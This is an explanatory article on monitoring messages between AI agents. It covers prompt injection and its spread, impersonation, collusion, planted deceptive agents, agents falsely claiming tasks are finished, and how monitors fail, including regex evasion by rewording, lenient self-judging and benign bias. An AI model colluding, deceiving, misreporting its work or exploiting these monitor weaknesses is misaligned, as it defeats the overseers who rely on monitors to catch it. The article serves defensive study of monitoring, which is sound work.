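# Monitoring messages between AI agents with language-model monitors: what they catch and what they miss

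## What agents send each other and how a monitor is judged

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by using a language model to choose each step. It can call a tool, such as a search engine or a booking system, and use the result to decide what to do next. In a multi-agent system, several agents divide a task and exchange messages. Some operators add a monitor agent, which takes no part in the task but reads what the other agents send and reports or blocks what it judges unsafe. The monitor usually runs on a language model too.

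*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller definition: two or more agents that make their own decisions, may hold information the others lack, and interact either directly or by changing an environment they share. Indirect interaction matters a good deal for monitoring because a spreadsheet that one agent edits and another opens is a channel between them, even if neither addresses the other. Modern agents also write to each other mostly in free-form language, whereas older distributed software used rigid interfaces, so a monitor has to interpret what messages mean as well as check their format.

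### What passes between agents

*Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gosmar and Dahl, 2026) builds a small group of travel-planning agents that makes a convenient running example. A planner structures the itinerary, a research agent looks up routes and prices, and a vendor agent proposes things to book. In the paper's log, the planner asks for a two-day New York trip with flights under $600 and a hotel near Midtown. The research agent answers that flights typically cost $300 to $700, and the vendor agent offers a direct flight for $540. All three post to one shared space, and each message is a record with a sender, a type, the text, metadata and a time.

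Agents from different companies need a common format. Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol Google published in April 2025, standardizes four objects, which *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains for developers. An agent card describes what an agent can do and how to reach it. A task is the unit of work that one agent hands to another, with an identifier, a history and a state such as "working" or "completed". A message carries text, raw bytes, a web link or structured data, and is meant for instructions, questions, answers and status updates (A2A Project, *Key concepts*). An artifact is what the task produces, such as a finished itinerary.

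Tool results take a different route. When the vendor agent queries its booking database, it may well use the Model Context Protocol, a separate standard for connecting an agent to tools and data. A2A treats the agent at the other end as opaque. Ghumare explains that the planner gets the vendor's card, a task identifier and the states the task passes through, but not the vendor's tools, memory, model or plan. A monitor that reads only A2A traffic doesn't get these either, so it can read the vendor's claim that the flight costs $540 but not the price the database returned. For monitoring, "messages" should therefore include chat turns, task hand-offs, shared files and any tool results the operator can obtain.

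### The threats a monitor looks for

Prompt injection is text that an agent reads as data but obeys as an instruction. In an obvious case from the travel log, a monitor needs only one message to detect the injection, because the vendor includes among its offers a line telling the other agents to drop their earlier instructions and book a nonrefundable ticket.

Injected text can also spread from one agent to another. For example, the research agent may copy it from a hotel's web page into its notes, and the planner may read those notes and repeat it in its own hand-offs. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) credits Lee and Tiwari with showing in 2024 that a compromised agent will copy a malicious prompt to the agents connected to it. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) measured the spread among assistants that shared files. Assistants that read an infected file adopted its contents in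 69% of cases with GPT-5.6 Luna and in every case with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each agent infected early infected 1.3 to 2.1 others on average. Agents often kept the planted goal but reworded the instruction to pass it on, so a monitor that searches for a fixed phrase could miss it. An agent may also be infected before its outgoing messages show any evidence. *Mind Viruses* (2026), a study of self-propagating ideas along chains of agents, counts an agent as infected when its files reflect the planted content and contain directives likely to make it spread that content the next time it runs.

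A data leak can happen in a single message, as when the planner pastes the traveller's passport number into a request for quotes. It can also build up over several messages. Gosmar and Dahl describe a participant that infers a user's location or identity through repeated questions. The vendor might ask which district the traveller prefers, then when she leaves home, then when she gets back, and no single question would reveal its aim.

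Impersonation means sending a message under another agent's name, such as a payment request to the planner that falsely appears to come from the research agent. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) includes spoofed messages between agents among its ten main risks. OWASP is an organisation that catalogues software security problems. The announcement of the list includes a real incident for six of the ten entries, but not for spoofed messages or for false signals that cascade through a pipeline, which suggests that documented cases were still scarce at the end of 2025. Reading a single message can expose a clumsy forgery, but a good one reads just like a genuine message, so exposing it requires checking the sender's credentials.

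Agents can send false statements even when no attacker is involved. If the research agent wrongly reports that a museum is open on Mondays, the planner plans Monday around the visit and the vendor offers tickets. The error is stated openly in a single message, but a monitor can recognise it only if it knows the museum's opening days or looks them up. Once three agents have repeated the claim, it also looks well confirmed.

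A compromised agent works against the system's purpose because someone attacked it or gave it a hostile instruction. For example, the vendor agent might have orders to favour one airline. Each offer would be a real flight at a real price, so the bias would show only across many offers that repeatedly leave out cheaper flights.

An outsider can get a similar effect without altering any agent's setup. He, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks*, tampered only with the messages going to one member of a group of GPT-4o agents. The attack succeeded more than 40% of the time in every setting and more than 70% in most. The success rate sometimes depended heavily on how the agents were connected. In one framework, the attacker got the group to give a wrong answer to biology questions 93% of the time when three agents worked in a chain, and 41%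 of the time in a tree, where agents discuss their answers before reporting upward. When the attacker only wanted the group to refuse to answer, the rates were nearly equal (96% against 94%). GPT-4o is an old model, and these rates may not carry over to current ones.

Collusion is two or more agents secretly coordinating toward a goal the operator has not approved. For example, the research agent could report slightly inflated prices for rival airlines, and the vendor could then offer a ticket that looks like a bargain. Neither message is suspicious on its own, and each agent's complete record may not be either, so any evidence lies in how the two records fit together. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues argue that even an observer who sees every message may find no evidence, because agents can coordinate in ways that look the same as ordinary interaction. They call their stance anticipatory,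 meaning that they include threats that the structure of these systems makes possible but that few people have yet observed in practice.

### Why operators use a separate monitor

Gosmar and Dahl think it is impractical for each agent to guard itself when agents come from many vendors, because every developer would have to build the same checks and would build them differently. With a separate monitor, the operator applies one set of rules to every agent and can change those rules without modifying the agents.

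The stronger reason is that an agent that sees only its own part of the conversation cannot compare what the vendor told it with what the vendor told someone else. More generally, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues call security in these systems "non-compositional", meaning that agents that are each safe individually can still make up an unsafe system. Testing the planner, the research agent and the vendor separately therefore doesn't show whether the three are safe together. An agent that has already obeyed an injected instruction also can't be relied on to notice that something is wrong.

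Separate monitors are already common practice for single agents. According to GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, leading AI companies have separate models review transcripts of what their internal agents did and flag suspicious activity, which human reviewers then judge. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) adds that third-party organisations and governments use such monitors too. (METR is a research organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities.)

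A view of the whole conversation is hard to get, however. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, point out that the records of what agents do are often split between several companies that don't share them, and that keeping and processing every model call, tool call and exchange becomes too expensive to be practical. In the travel group, the vendor agent probably belongs to another firm, so the planner's operator can monitor only the messages that agent sends. Relying on one monitor also concentrates the risk, because its mistakes affect the whole group.

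### Counting catches and false alarms

A monitor agent commonly gives each message a risk score between 0 and 1 and raises an alarm when the score is above a threshold. In an example with invented numbers, the operator of the travel group tests a monitor on 100 attacks and 100 harmless messages, and the monitor gives each message one of four scores.

| Risk score | Attacks | Harmless messages |
|---|---|---|
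| 0.95 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.80 | 70 | 9 |
| 0.50 | 15 | 30 |
| 0.10 | 5 | 60 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

Put the threshold at 0.70, and the monitor raises 90 alarms: 80 for attacks and 10 for harmless messages.

- Recall, or the detection rate, is the share of real attacks that raise an alarm: 80/100, or 80%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless messages that raise an alarm: 10/100, or 10%.
- Precision is the share of alarms that are real attacks: 80/90, or 89%. It is this high only because half the test messages are attacks, and it would drop sharply in traffic where attacks are rare.
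- F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), here 0.84. It stays close to the worse of the two. A monitor that flagged a single attack and nothing else would have perfect precision and an F1 of about 0.02.

Gosmar and Dahl used the language model Gemma 4 12B as a monitor. It caught 419 of 500 synthetic attacks and wrongly flagged 57 of 500 harmless messages, for a recall of 84%, a false-positive rate of 11%, a precision of 88% and an F1 of 0.86.

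All four measures change when the threshold moves. AUROC does not depend on a threshold, which is much of its appeal. It is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless message, with a tie counting as half; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table allows 100 × 100 = 10,000 such pairs. Each of the ten attacks at 0.95 outscores 99 harmless messages and ties with one, for 99.5 points. Each attack at 0.80 earns 94.5 points, each at 0.50 earns 75, and each at 0.10 earns 30:

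AUROC = (10 × 99.5 + 70 × 94.5 + 15 × 75 + 5 × 30) / 10,000 ≈ 0.89

Suppose the operator can tolerate a false-positive rate of only 1%. That limit is reasonable because, as Srikumar and Nguyen note, somebody has to review what automated systems flag, and security analysts already face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false. In a system that passes 10,000 harmless messages a day, a 10% rate means 1,000 unnecessary reviews and a 1% rate means 100. To get down to 1% on the test set, the operator must raise the threshold above 0.80, and the monitor then catches only 10 attacks out of 100, even though its AUROC is still 0.89.

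Recall is low because of the nine harmless messages that scored 0.80. If the monitor had scored them at 0.10, recall at a 1% false-positive rate would rise from 10% to 80%, while AUROC would rise only from 0.89 to 0.94. AUROC gives every pair of harmful and harmless messages equal weight, and most pairs involve harmless messages whose scores are too low to set off an alarm. An operator with a tight limit on false alarms cares almost entirely about the few harmless messages with the highest scores.

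*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) found the same problem in a real monitor, a lightweight one tested on 1,882 records of agents at work, 771 of which ended in failure. These were failures rather than attacks, but the arithmetic is the same. The monitor reached an AUROC of 0.745, yet at a 5% alarm budget it caught 4.8% of the failures, about what flagging at random would catch. It caught about half of the failures that ended nine or more steps after the trouble began, but none of those that ended within three steps, which made up 61% of the failures.

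*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compares detectors of false success, where an agent reports a task as done when it isn't. It compares them at a fixed flag rate, the share of all runs that the operator is willing to have flagged. When each detector flagged a tenth of the runs, a fast detector that works from the structure of the run found 72% of the false successes, while the best language-model judge found 13%, barely better than chance. Half of the fast detector's flags were false alarms.

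## Reading the meaning of a message with a language model

Semantic inspection means judging a message by its meaning. The monitor gives a language model the message and a fixed question about what might be wrong with it, then uses the answer to decide whether to raise an alarm.

### From a message to a flag

The monitor that Gosmar and Dahl built for their travel agents does this for every message that the planner, the research agent or the vendor posts. It inserts the message and the surrounding conversation into a fixed classification prompt and sends the result to a language model. The model returns scores between 0 and 1 for five risks: prompt injection, data exfiltration (passing private data to someone who shouldn't have it), hallucination (a false or unsupported claim), tool abuse, and identity attacks such as impersonation. Ordinary software then flags the message if the injection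 score is at least 0.70 or any other score is at least 0.50, without using the model's overall judgment of the message.

In a logged alert from the prototype, the model scored the vendor's injected line about the nonrefundable ticket 0.90 for prompt injection. It scored the line 0 for hallucination because the text made no factual claim. The 0.90 was above the 0.70 threshold, so the monitor raised an alarm. The alert showed the reviewer the message, the score and a one-sentence reason.

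Keeping the scores separate from the decision lets the operator adjust the thresholds without changing the prompt. The operator also has to decide what happens when the model doesn't return five valid scores. Gosmar and Dahl's monitor then treats the message as unresolved rather than harmless, but this never happened in their tests.

The older method is a regular expression, a pattern of characters that software searches for in the text. The prototype uses four. One matches "ignore", "forget" or "disregard" when "rule", "instruction" or "previous" follows within 80 characters. Another matches words such as "password", "secret" and "token". The third matches phrases about switching off safety features, and the fourth matches the names of files that usually hold credentials. Checking a message against all four takes a small fraction of a millisecond, while a language model on the same laptop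 needed several seconds.

The patterns match wording regardless of meaning, so they flag harmless messages and miss attacks. For example, they flag the planner's message "Forget the previous hotel, she wants to stay in Brooklyn" and an offer of a room overlooking a secret garden. An attacker can avoid them by rewording a request. A language model should be able to handle both cases, and Gosmar and Dahl tested how well one does.

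### A test with deliberately awkward messages

The November 2026 revision of the paper reports results on 1,000 messages, half of them attacks. Grok 4.7 wrote all the messages, following guidelines for each category. The two monitor models, Gemma 4 12B and Qwen3 8B, are small enough to run on a laptop. They come from different model families than Grok, so neither judged text it might have written itself.

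The harmless half is deliberately difficult. It includes itinerary changes worded like attempts to override instructions, quotations of attacks, authorised data exports, and discussions of security holes, so a monitor that reacts to alarming words would do badly on it. For hallucination, the attacks are 40 false statements, 30 unsupported ones and 30 prompts meant to elicit made-up content, and the harmless half includes 40 true statements and 40 ordinary factual questions for comparison.

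Each message's label came from the guideline that Grok followed. Two people independently relabelled a sample of 100 messages without seeing the original labels. They agreed with each other on whether a message was an attack in 97 cases. One agreed with the original labels in 98 cases and the other in 99. The labels are probably sound, though this check covered only a tenth of the messages.

The language model, Gemma, found more than three times as many attacks as the four patterns, with about the same number of false alarms. Gemma's recall was 83.8% and its false-positive rate was 11.4%, compared with 26.0% and 10.0% for the patterns.

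| Messages flagged | Out of | Gemma 4 12B | Qwen3 8B | Four patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy attacks | 180 | 180 | 131 | 130 |
| Medium attacks | 185 | 146 | 51 | 0 |
| Hard attacks | 135 | 93 | 35 | 0 |
| All attacks | 500 | 419 | 217 | 130 |
| Harmless messages | 500 | 57 | 11 | 50 |

The comparison is somewhat biased against the patterns, as Gosmar and Dahl acknowledge. An attack counts as easy largely because it contains the phrases that the patterns search for, so the patterns' zeros on medium and hard attacks are partly a result of how the attacks were graded. The false alarms are partly a result of the choice of test messages, since all 50 came from harmless messages containing those phrases. On ordinary traffic, the patterns might catch more attacks and raise fewer false alarms. Attacks that avoid the stock phrases are harder for a language model too. Gemma's recall drops from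 100% on easy attacks to 79% on medium and 69% on hard ones, which the bias against the patterns doesn't explain.

The wording of harmless messages also affected Gemma's verdicts. According to the paper's counts for combined detectors, Gemma flagged 23 of the 50 harmless messages that matched a pattern (46%) and 34 of the other 450 (8%). Some of the 50 quote real attacks and are hard to judge for other reasons, but a monitor that could fully distinguish mentioning an attack from making one wouldn't show a gap this wide. Qwen flagged only 3 of the 50.

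Qwen gave consistently lower scores on the same scale, and it missed 150 of the 200 prompt injections and 41 of the 50 identity attacks. When the pair adjusted the thresholds, they found that the lower scores caused most of these misses, rather than a failure to recognise attacks. An operator who swaps one monitor model for another and keeps the old thresholds could lose half of the detections without noticing.

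Gemma's results by category were uneven:

| Type of attack | Caught by Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|
| Data exfiltration | 100 of 100 |
| Tool abuse | 47 of 50 |
| Identity attack | 44 of 50 |
| Prompt injection | 160 of 200 |
| Hallucination | 68 of 100 |

Leaked data is visible in the message itself, but Gemma could spot a false claim only from what it already knew, because the test gave it no way to look anything up. Gosmar and Dahl's design allows lookups. If an agent claims that the Eiffel Tower is 500 metres tall, the monitor would fetch the true height, 324 metres, from a trusted source and attach it to the alert. They haven't tested this part of the design, though it would probably help most with false statements.

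False claims that a task is finished raise the same difficulty. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, simple text classifiers, which weight distinctive words without interpreting them, found four to eight times as many false claims as the best language-model judge for the same amount of human review. The classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.83 on one set of agent tasks and 0.95 on another. They had the advantage of training on labelled examples from the same kind of task, so they aren't a general substitute. Where the stakes are high, the paper recommends checking the agent's claim directly against the state of the system, for instance by looking for the booking in the database.

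### Larger models and longer records

Gosmar and Dahl's figures have several limits. A language model wrote the messages, and its style may make the attacks easier for another language model to spot than attacks written by people. Nearly every conversation in the set is a single message, and their separate test on longer conversations left out the language models. They used one prompt and two small models. They also didn't test collusion. Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) found in *ORBIT* that a monitor checking one action at a time gave no measurable protection against collusion.

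Larger models have detected prompt injection far more accurately than Gemma, which scored 160 out of 200. In *PromptArmor*, Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) asked off-the-shelf models to find and remove injected instructions in tool results before an agent read them. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark that pairs the tasks of simulated banking, chat, travel and office agents with attackers' goals in 629 combinations. GPT-4.1 missed 0.13% of the contaminated results and wrongly flagged 0.56% of the clean ones. The older GPT-3.5 missed 15.74% and wrongly flagged 11.24%, which is roughly similar to Gemma's performance.

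A better model explains part of this difference, but the AgentDojo test was also easier. Every attack in it used one of four well-known templates, most of which introduce the injected text with a conspicuous phrase. They resemble Gosmar and Dahl's easy attacks, all of which Gemma caught. Tool results are also easier to judge than messages between agents. A list of bank transactions should not contain instructions, so any instruction in it is suspect, whereas agents routinely give each other instructions and the monitor has to work out which are legitimate. The wording of the monitor's prompt also matters, since Shi and colleagues found that naive prompts made for an ineffective defence.

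Larger models appear much less accurate on longer material. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 1,000 synthetic records of single agents at work, each with user requests, tool calls and results. Of these records, 497 were unsafe. The records average nine turns, and in some of them the cause of the harm appears several turns before the harm itself. GPT-5.4 recognised 87.1% of the unsafe records, but its precision of 68.5% implies that it also flagged about 40% of the safe ones. Gemini 3 Flash recognised 71.0% of the unsafe records and, by the same arithmetic, flagged about 18% of the safe ones. At these rates, an operator whose agents mostly behave well would spend nearly all of the review time on false alarms.

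Models built as safety filters don't necessarily do better. Llama Guard 3, which Meta made to screen chatbot conversations for harmful content, recognised 3.8% of the unsafe records. A dangerous tool call can be worded politely, so a filter trained on offensive or harmful chat has little to detect.

Li and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 correctly classified 90.8% of the records in R-Judge, an older benchmark built from real agent interactions, but 69.0% of those in their own benchmark. They attribute the gap to their benchmark's longer records, which contain about eight times as much text, and to its wider range of tools and delayed triggers, so the result doesn't show that monitors do better on real traffic. Both benchmarks consist of one agent's work with its tools, so they are only indirect evidence about monitoring messages between agents.

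### Noticing a threat and naming it

Gemma flagged 44 of the 50 identity attacks but put only 8 of them in the right category. It labeled 9 as data exfiltration and most of the rest as prompt injection. One likely reason is that messages from different attack categories can look similar. For example, a payment request forged in the research agent's name looks like a prompt injection because it appears as an unexpected instruction.

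Ambiguous labels can't be the main explanation, because the two human annotators, working from the same text, chose the same category for 92 of their 100 messages. Four of their eight disagreements were between data exfiltration and identity attack, which Gemma also had trouble telling apart.

The confusion matters when software acts on the label. Suppose someone forges that payment request and the monitor calls it a prompt injection. In Gosmar and Dahl's prototype, the usual response to a serious injection is to quarantine the sender. The system would quarantine the research agent, which is the sender on record but didn't send the message, and the forger could carry on under another name. The right response would be to revoke the credentials that made the forgery possible. A flag from a monitor like Gemma may be good enough to hold a message back or send it to a person, but the category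 the monitor assigns shouldn't decide the remedy without other evidence.

Larger models have the same trouble. In Li and colleagues' test, GPT-5.4 correctly identified the source of the risk, from eight categories, in 33.6% of the unsafe records. It identified what the agent had done wrong, from fourteen categories, in 13.5%. Human annotators agreed on the second task only 67.3% of the time, so some of these errors reflect unclear categories. The models' accuracy on the first task depended on the source of the risk. GPT-5.4 named the source correctly 73.8% of the time when a user had openly asked for something harmful, but almost never when the tool itself was malicious. An operator would most want to know about a malicious tool, because it will affect every agent that uses it.

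Training on labelled examples helps. *AgentDoG* (2026) presents a small guard model trained for this kind of diagnosis. On an earlier version of Li and colleagues' benchmark, it correctly identified the source in 82.0% of unsafe records, compared with 41.6% for the best of five general models. On the current version, which has longer records and more tools, an AgentDoG model of the same size scored 46.8%. That is still better than GPT-5.4, but the drop suggests that some of what the model learned was specific to the earlier version.

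### Questioning agents that hide their intent

All of these monitors depend on something in the text looking wrong, so they have much less evidence to use against a compromised agent that stays helpful and polite. In *Who's the Mole?*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) planted one such agent in small groups of GPT-4o-mini agents and gave it one of four behaviours. It argued for an inferior but defensible solution, steered the group towards a slightly different problem, presented invented facts as common knowledge, or overloaded the work with needless analysis.

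When the agents discussed programming problems as equals, invented facts cut their success rate from 84% to 55%, and a shifted problem cut it to 51%. Needless analysis harmed the answers less, but on one set of multiple-choice questions it raised a group's token use from about 6,500 per question to 10,900.

Xie and colleagues built AgentXposed to find the agent at fault. A language model first reads each agent's role and early messages, then scores the agent out of 10 on the six traits of HEXACO, a personality model from psychology: honesty-humility, emotionality, extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness. Xie and colleagues chose HEXACO because psychologists have linked low honesty-humility to deceitful and exploitative behaviour.

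The language model rescores the agent as the conversation goes on. If *s*ₖ(0) is the agent's first score on trait *k* and *s*ₖ(*t*) its score after turn *t*, the method averages the absolute changes:

Δ(*t*) = (1/6) × Σₖ |*s*ₖ(*t*) − *s*ₖ(0)|

Questioning begins when Δ, the average change in trait scores, exceeds 1. In an invented example, the vendor starts with a 7 on all six traits. After several one-sided offers, its honesty score falls to 3, agreeableness to 5 and conscientiousness to 6. The average change is (4 + 2 + 1)/6, or about 1.17, so the vendor is questioned.

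The questions follow the Reid technique, a method of police interrogation. The monitor points out inconsistencies, presents evidence of possible deception and plays down the seriousness of the deception to encourage an admission. It rescores the agent after each answer and uses the size of the total change to decide whether to name the agent as malicious. In one case from the paper, a group had to identify a battle, and the planted agent argued for Uhud when the correct answer was Badr, citing only historians who supported its case. Its scores for honesty, agreeableness and conscientiousness fell. Under questioning it became more conciliatory but still avoided the evidence against it.

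The method worked moderately well. Its F1 was 0.78 to 0.81 for agents that pushed an inferior answer and 0.71 to 0.74 for those that invented facts or shifted the problem. It was weakest against agents that stalled with needless analysis, with an F1 of 0.65 to 0.70, and it missed 44% of them when the agents worked as equals. Xie and colleagues also planted agents that made no effort to hide, which either stated false facts outright or wrote with an openly manipulative personality. F1 for these was above 0.89 in groups with a central coordinator.

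It is hard to tell how much the psychology contributes. Xie and colleagues compared HEXACO with two other personality inventories, the Myers-Briggs types and the Big Five, and HEXACO did best. But their published HEXACO instructions also tell the model to look for overcomplication, irrelevant factors and attempts to steer the group to suboptimal solutions, a list that nearly describes the planted habits. The Big Five instructions contain no such list, so HEXACO's advantage could come mostly from the list rather than the traits. Testing a monitor that gets the same list but no personality scores would settle the question, but the paper doesn't do this.

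The detection figures also come only from multiple-choice questions, where an agent that keeps defending a wrong answer stands out. In the travel group, nobody can say for certain which hotel is best, so an agent defending a bad choice may be harder to spot. Questioning also works only if the agent answers. The planner's operator can question its own agents, but a vendor agent from another company may ignore questions unrelated to bookings.

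### Weaknesses of the monitor's own model

A monitor has to read text that an attacker controls, so an injected instruction reaches the monitor as well as its target. Shi and colleagues show that a monitor can still catch these instructions. At least one of their four attack templates succeeded against undefended agents running on GPT-4.1 in 55% of the scenarios, but the same model missed almost no injected instructions when its job was to look for them. A model is evidently less likely to follow an injected instruction when it is examining the text for instructions than when it is using the text to do a task. Shi and colleagues also report that their defence withstood attacks designed to get around it, though that result depends on how skilled the attackers were.

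An attacker who fools a monitor can do less damage if the monitor can only return scores in a fixed format, because the attacker can't make it book a ticket or send a file. But the fooled monitor can still give an attack a score of 0, which may be enough for the attack to succeed.

Models can also be less reliable when they judge their own work. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate the same actions, presented either as material from a user in a fresh conversation or as something the model had just done. In one coding test, ratings in a fresh conversation separated working code from faulty code with an AUROC of 0.99. That fell to 0.92 when the model rated its code in a follow-up turn, and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the code in the same reply. The change was mostly that models gave bad code higher ratings, which is the worse error for a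 monitor.

The effect can be large in individual cases. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve a code change that followed a prompt injection when it judged the change as its own. In a simulation with confidential documents, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, but at 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Letting the models reason more did not consistently help. The action's position in the conversation mattered, whereas telling a model that it had written the code typically changed its rating by less than half a point out of ten.

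A separate monitor agent that receives every message as fresh text avoids most of this problem. Operators can save money by asking the working agent a follow-up question about its own conduct instead, but this leaves the problem in place. The usual test of a monitor, on a stored collection of other models' actions, may not reveal it. When the model in the coding test rated code by another model, its AUROC stayed at 0.99 even in the follow-up format, so the self-check would have scored very well on such a test.

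A monitor may be lenient towards models from its own family even in a fresh conversation. *CAREBench* (2026), a benchmark of how language models respond in situations that put children at risk, used Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 to judge responses from those same model families. After allowing for how strict each judge was and how good each model's responses were, it found that judges were less likely to call a response unacceptable when it came from their own family. The effect was modest, and judging advice about children differs considerably from judging messages between agents, but the finding still matters to operators who run both the agents and the monitor on models from one company. Gosmar and Dahl's figures don't show how many attacks this leniency would let through, because Grok wrote the messages and neither monitor model was from its family.

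## Detecting threats from behaviour and from who talks to whom

Behavioural analytics looks for threats in how agents act: how often they write, how long their messages are, how much they repeat themselves, which tools they use and whom they write to. It makes little or no use of what a message means, so polite wording does not help an attack avoid detection. Many of these checks require only timing and counting, and Gosmar and Dahl found that theirs took well under a thousandth of a second per message.

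### Learning what normal looks like

The monitor first records the chosen features for each agent. It then builds a baseline of normal values from traffic the operator believes to be harmless, and gives new activity a risk score that grows with the distance from that baseline.

Gosmar and Dahl use a simple check for messages that are unusually long for their sender. Once a sender has posted at least six messages in a conversation, it flags a new one that is at least 20 words longer than the sender's average and more than four standard deviations above it. The standard deviation measures how widely values spread around their average. Suppose the vendor's offers in the travel group average 15 words with a standard deviation of 2. A new offer must then have at least 35 words to meet the first condition and more than 23 to meet the second, so a 40-word offer raises an alarm.

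Some rules use a fixed limit and need no baseline. The same check raises an alarm when one sender posts more than eight messages within ten seconds, including the current one. In an invented example, the vendor posts at 0, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9, 11 and 11.5 seconds. The monitor recounts at each new message:

| Time of new message | Vendor's messages in the last ten seconds | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 9 s | 8 | No |
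| 11 s | 8 | No |
| 11.5 s | 9 | Yes |

At 11 seconds the count stays at eight because the first message is more than ten seconds old and has dropped out. No other message drops out in the next half second, so the next message raises the count to nine and sets off the alarm.

The alarm shows only that the vendor posted messages unusually fast. The vendor may be flooding the shared space to hide a cheaper offer, or the planner may have asked for ten hotels and received each one in a separate message.

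### Repeated questions, hostile and honest

Almost every conversation in Gosmar and Dahl's main test was a single message, so a behavioural check had very little behaviour to examine. They wrote a second set of 100 synthetic conversations, each 7 to 12 turns long, and ran the behavioural check and their four text patterns on it. A conversation counted as flagged if any message in it raised an alarm.

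| Type of conversation | Number | Flagged by text patterns | Flagged by behavioural check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated probing | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Message bursts | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Gradual escalation | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Switching between senders | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| All hostile | 50 | 23 | 40 |
| Long but ordinary | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Legitimate repeated questions | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| All harmless | 50 | 0 | 25 |

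The behavioural check caught 80% of the hostile conversations, compared with 46% for the text patterns, but it also flagged every conversation in which an agent had a legitimate reason to repeat a question.

The rule for repeated probing shows why. It flags a message containing a four-word phrase, with at least two meaningful words, that the sender has already used in two or more earlier messages. This flags the vendor's third request for "the traveller's passport number", but also the research agent's third request for "the hotel's cancellation deadline" when nobody has answered the first two. The requests differ in what the sender wants to know and whether it has a legitimate reason to know it, but the rule checks neither. Changing the threshold wouldn't help much, because an honest agent may well repeat itself as often as a hostile one.

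The check also misses some threats because it ignores content. A vendor may ask several differently worded questions to work out when the traveller's home will be empty, and never repeat a phrase. The check missed all ten conversations with sender switching, probably because it keeps a separate history for each sender, so a new name starts with an empty record.

The 50% false-positive rate depends heavily on the mix of conversations, because Gosmar and Dahl made half of the harmless ones repetitive. None of the 25 long, ordinary conversations triggered an alarm. An operator whose agents rarely repeat a question would see far fewer false alarms, but agents that retry failed requests could produce many. At the level of individual messages, the check flagged 94 of 289 hostile messages and 150 of 668 harmless ones, so most of the messages it flagged were harmless.

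Gosmar and Dahl conclude that such a check should be an input to a language model or a coordinating agent, not the sole basis for a decision. That seems right, though their test doesn't show how well a language model would distinguish the two kinds of repetition.

### How much history a language model needs

A language model can also read a record of behaviour and judge the pattern. *Detection of Adversarial Intent in Human-AI Teams Using LLMs* (Musaffar, Singh and Bullo, 2026) tested this on records of a trivia game in which 25 teams, each with three people and an AI assistant, played 25 rounds. After discussing a question, the people divided their trust among their teammates. The assistant used a strategy learned by reinforcement to win trust and then exploit it. It helped the team for the first ten rounds and worked against it for the remaining fifteen.

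The monitor received the chat, each player's choices and the trust ratings, but not the questions or the answer options. It observed ten rounds, five rounds or one, and then had to decide whether the assistant was hostile. The assistant was hostile in half of the ten-round and five-round samples, so guessing would be right 50% of the time on those.

With a window of ten rounds, OpenAI's o3 was right 82.0% of the time and GPT-4.1 81.2%. Cutting the window to five rounds barely changed these figures (82.4% and 79.4%). GPT-4o did no better than chance even with ten rounds. With a single round, every model without special training classified every sample as harmless, so none raised a false alarm or detected a threat. Musaffar and colleagues call this tendency a benign bias and found it stronger in smaller models and with shorter windows.

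Fine-tuning, which means further training on examples, removed the bias. After training on 50 single rounds, GPT-4.1-mini caught every hostile round but wrongly flagged about 18% of the helpful ones. If false alarms occurred independently, an honest assistant would have an 86% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once in ten rounds. The monitor therefore has to wait for several flagged rounds before it labels the assistant hostile, and accuracy peaked at about 78% with a threshold of three flagged rounds. Waiting does little harm in a trivia game, but a vendor agent that can take payments might do most of its damage before the third flag.

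A monitor would probably do worse on ordinary agent traffic than these figures suggest. The trust ratings showed how suspicious the human players already were, and groups of agents don't normally publish anything like that. The assistant also turned hostile at the same point in every game, so a fine-tuned model could have learned to recognise late rounds instead of hostile ones. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the monitor received the correct answers, since one passage lists them in the input and another says they were excluded. A monitor that had them could have counted how often the assistant was wrong.

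Musaffar and colleagues also point out that their assistant wasn't trying to fool the monitor. An assistant that knew about the benign bias might deliberately try to look cooperative.

### A baseline for a whole system

Written rules cover only the patterns someone anticipated. *LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2026) trains a detector on ordinary runs of a multi-agent system and flags runs that depart from them. It has one layer for logging, one for detecting anomalies and one for explaining them.

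The logging layer records every call to a language model or a tool, and when the application and each agent start and finish. The entry for a model call includes its text, duration and number of tokens (word fragments). The entry for a tool call includes the tool's name and how often the agent has used it so far.

The detection layer uses autoencoders, neural networks that compress their input and then rebuild it. An autoencoder trained only on normal runs rebuilds those well and unfamiliar ones less well, so the difference between the input and the rebuilt version serves as an anomaly score. Suppose an AI travel agent usually makes about four tool calls and one day makes thirty. The network will tend to rebuild something closer to four, and the large error raises an alarm.

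LumiMAS trains one autoencoder on execution figures, such as durations and tool counts, and another on the agents' text, which it first converts into vectors (lists of numbers that place similar texts close together). A third autoencoder combines the compressed output of the first two. The training data included more than 2,000 harmless runs from each application.

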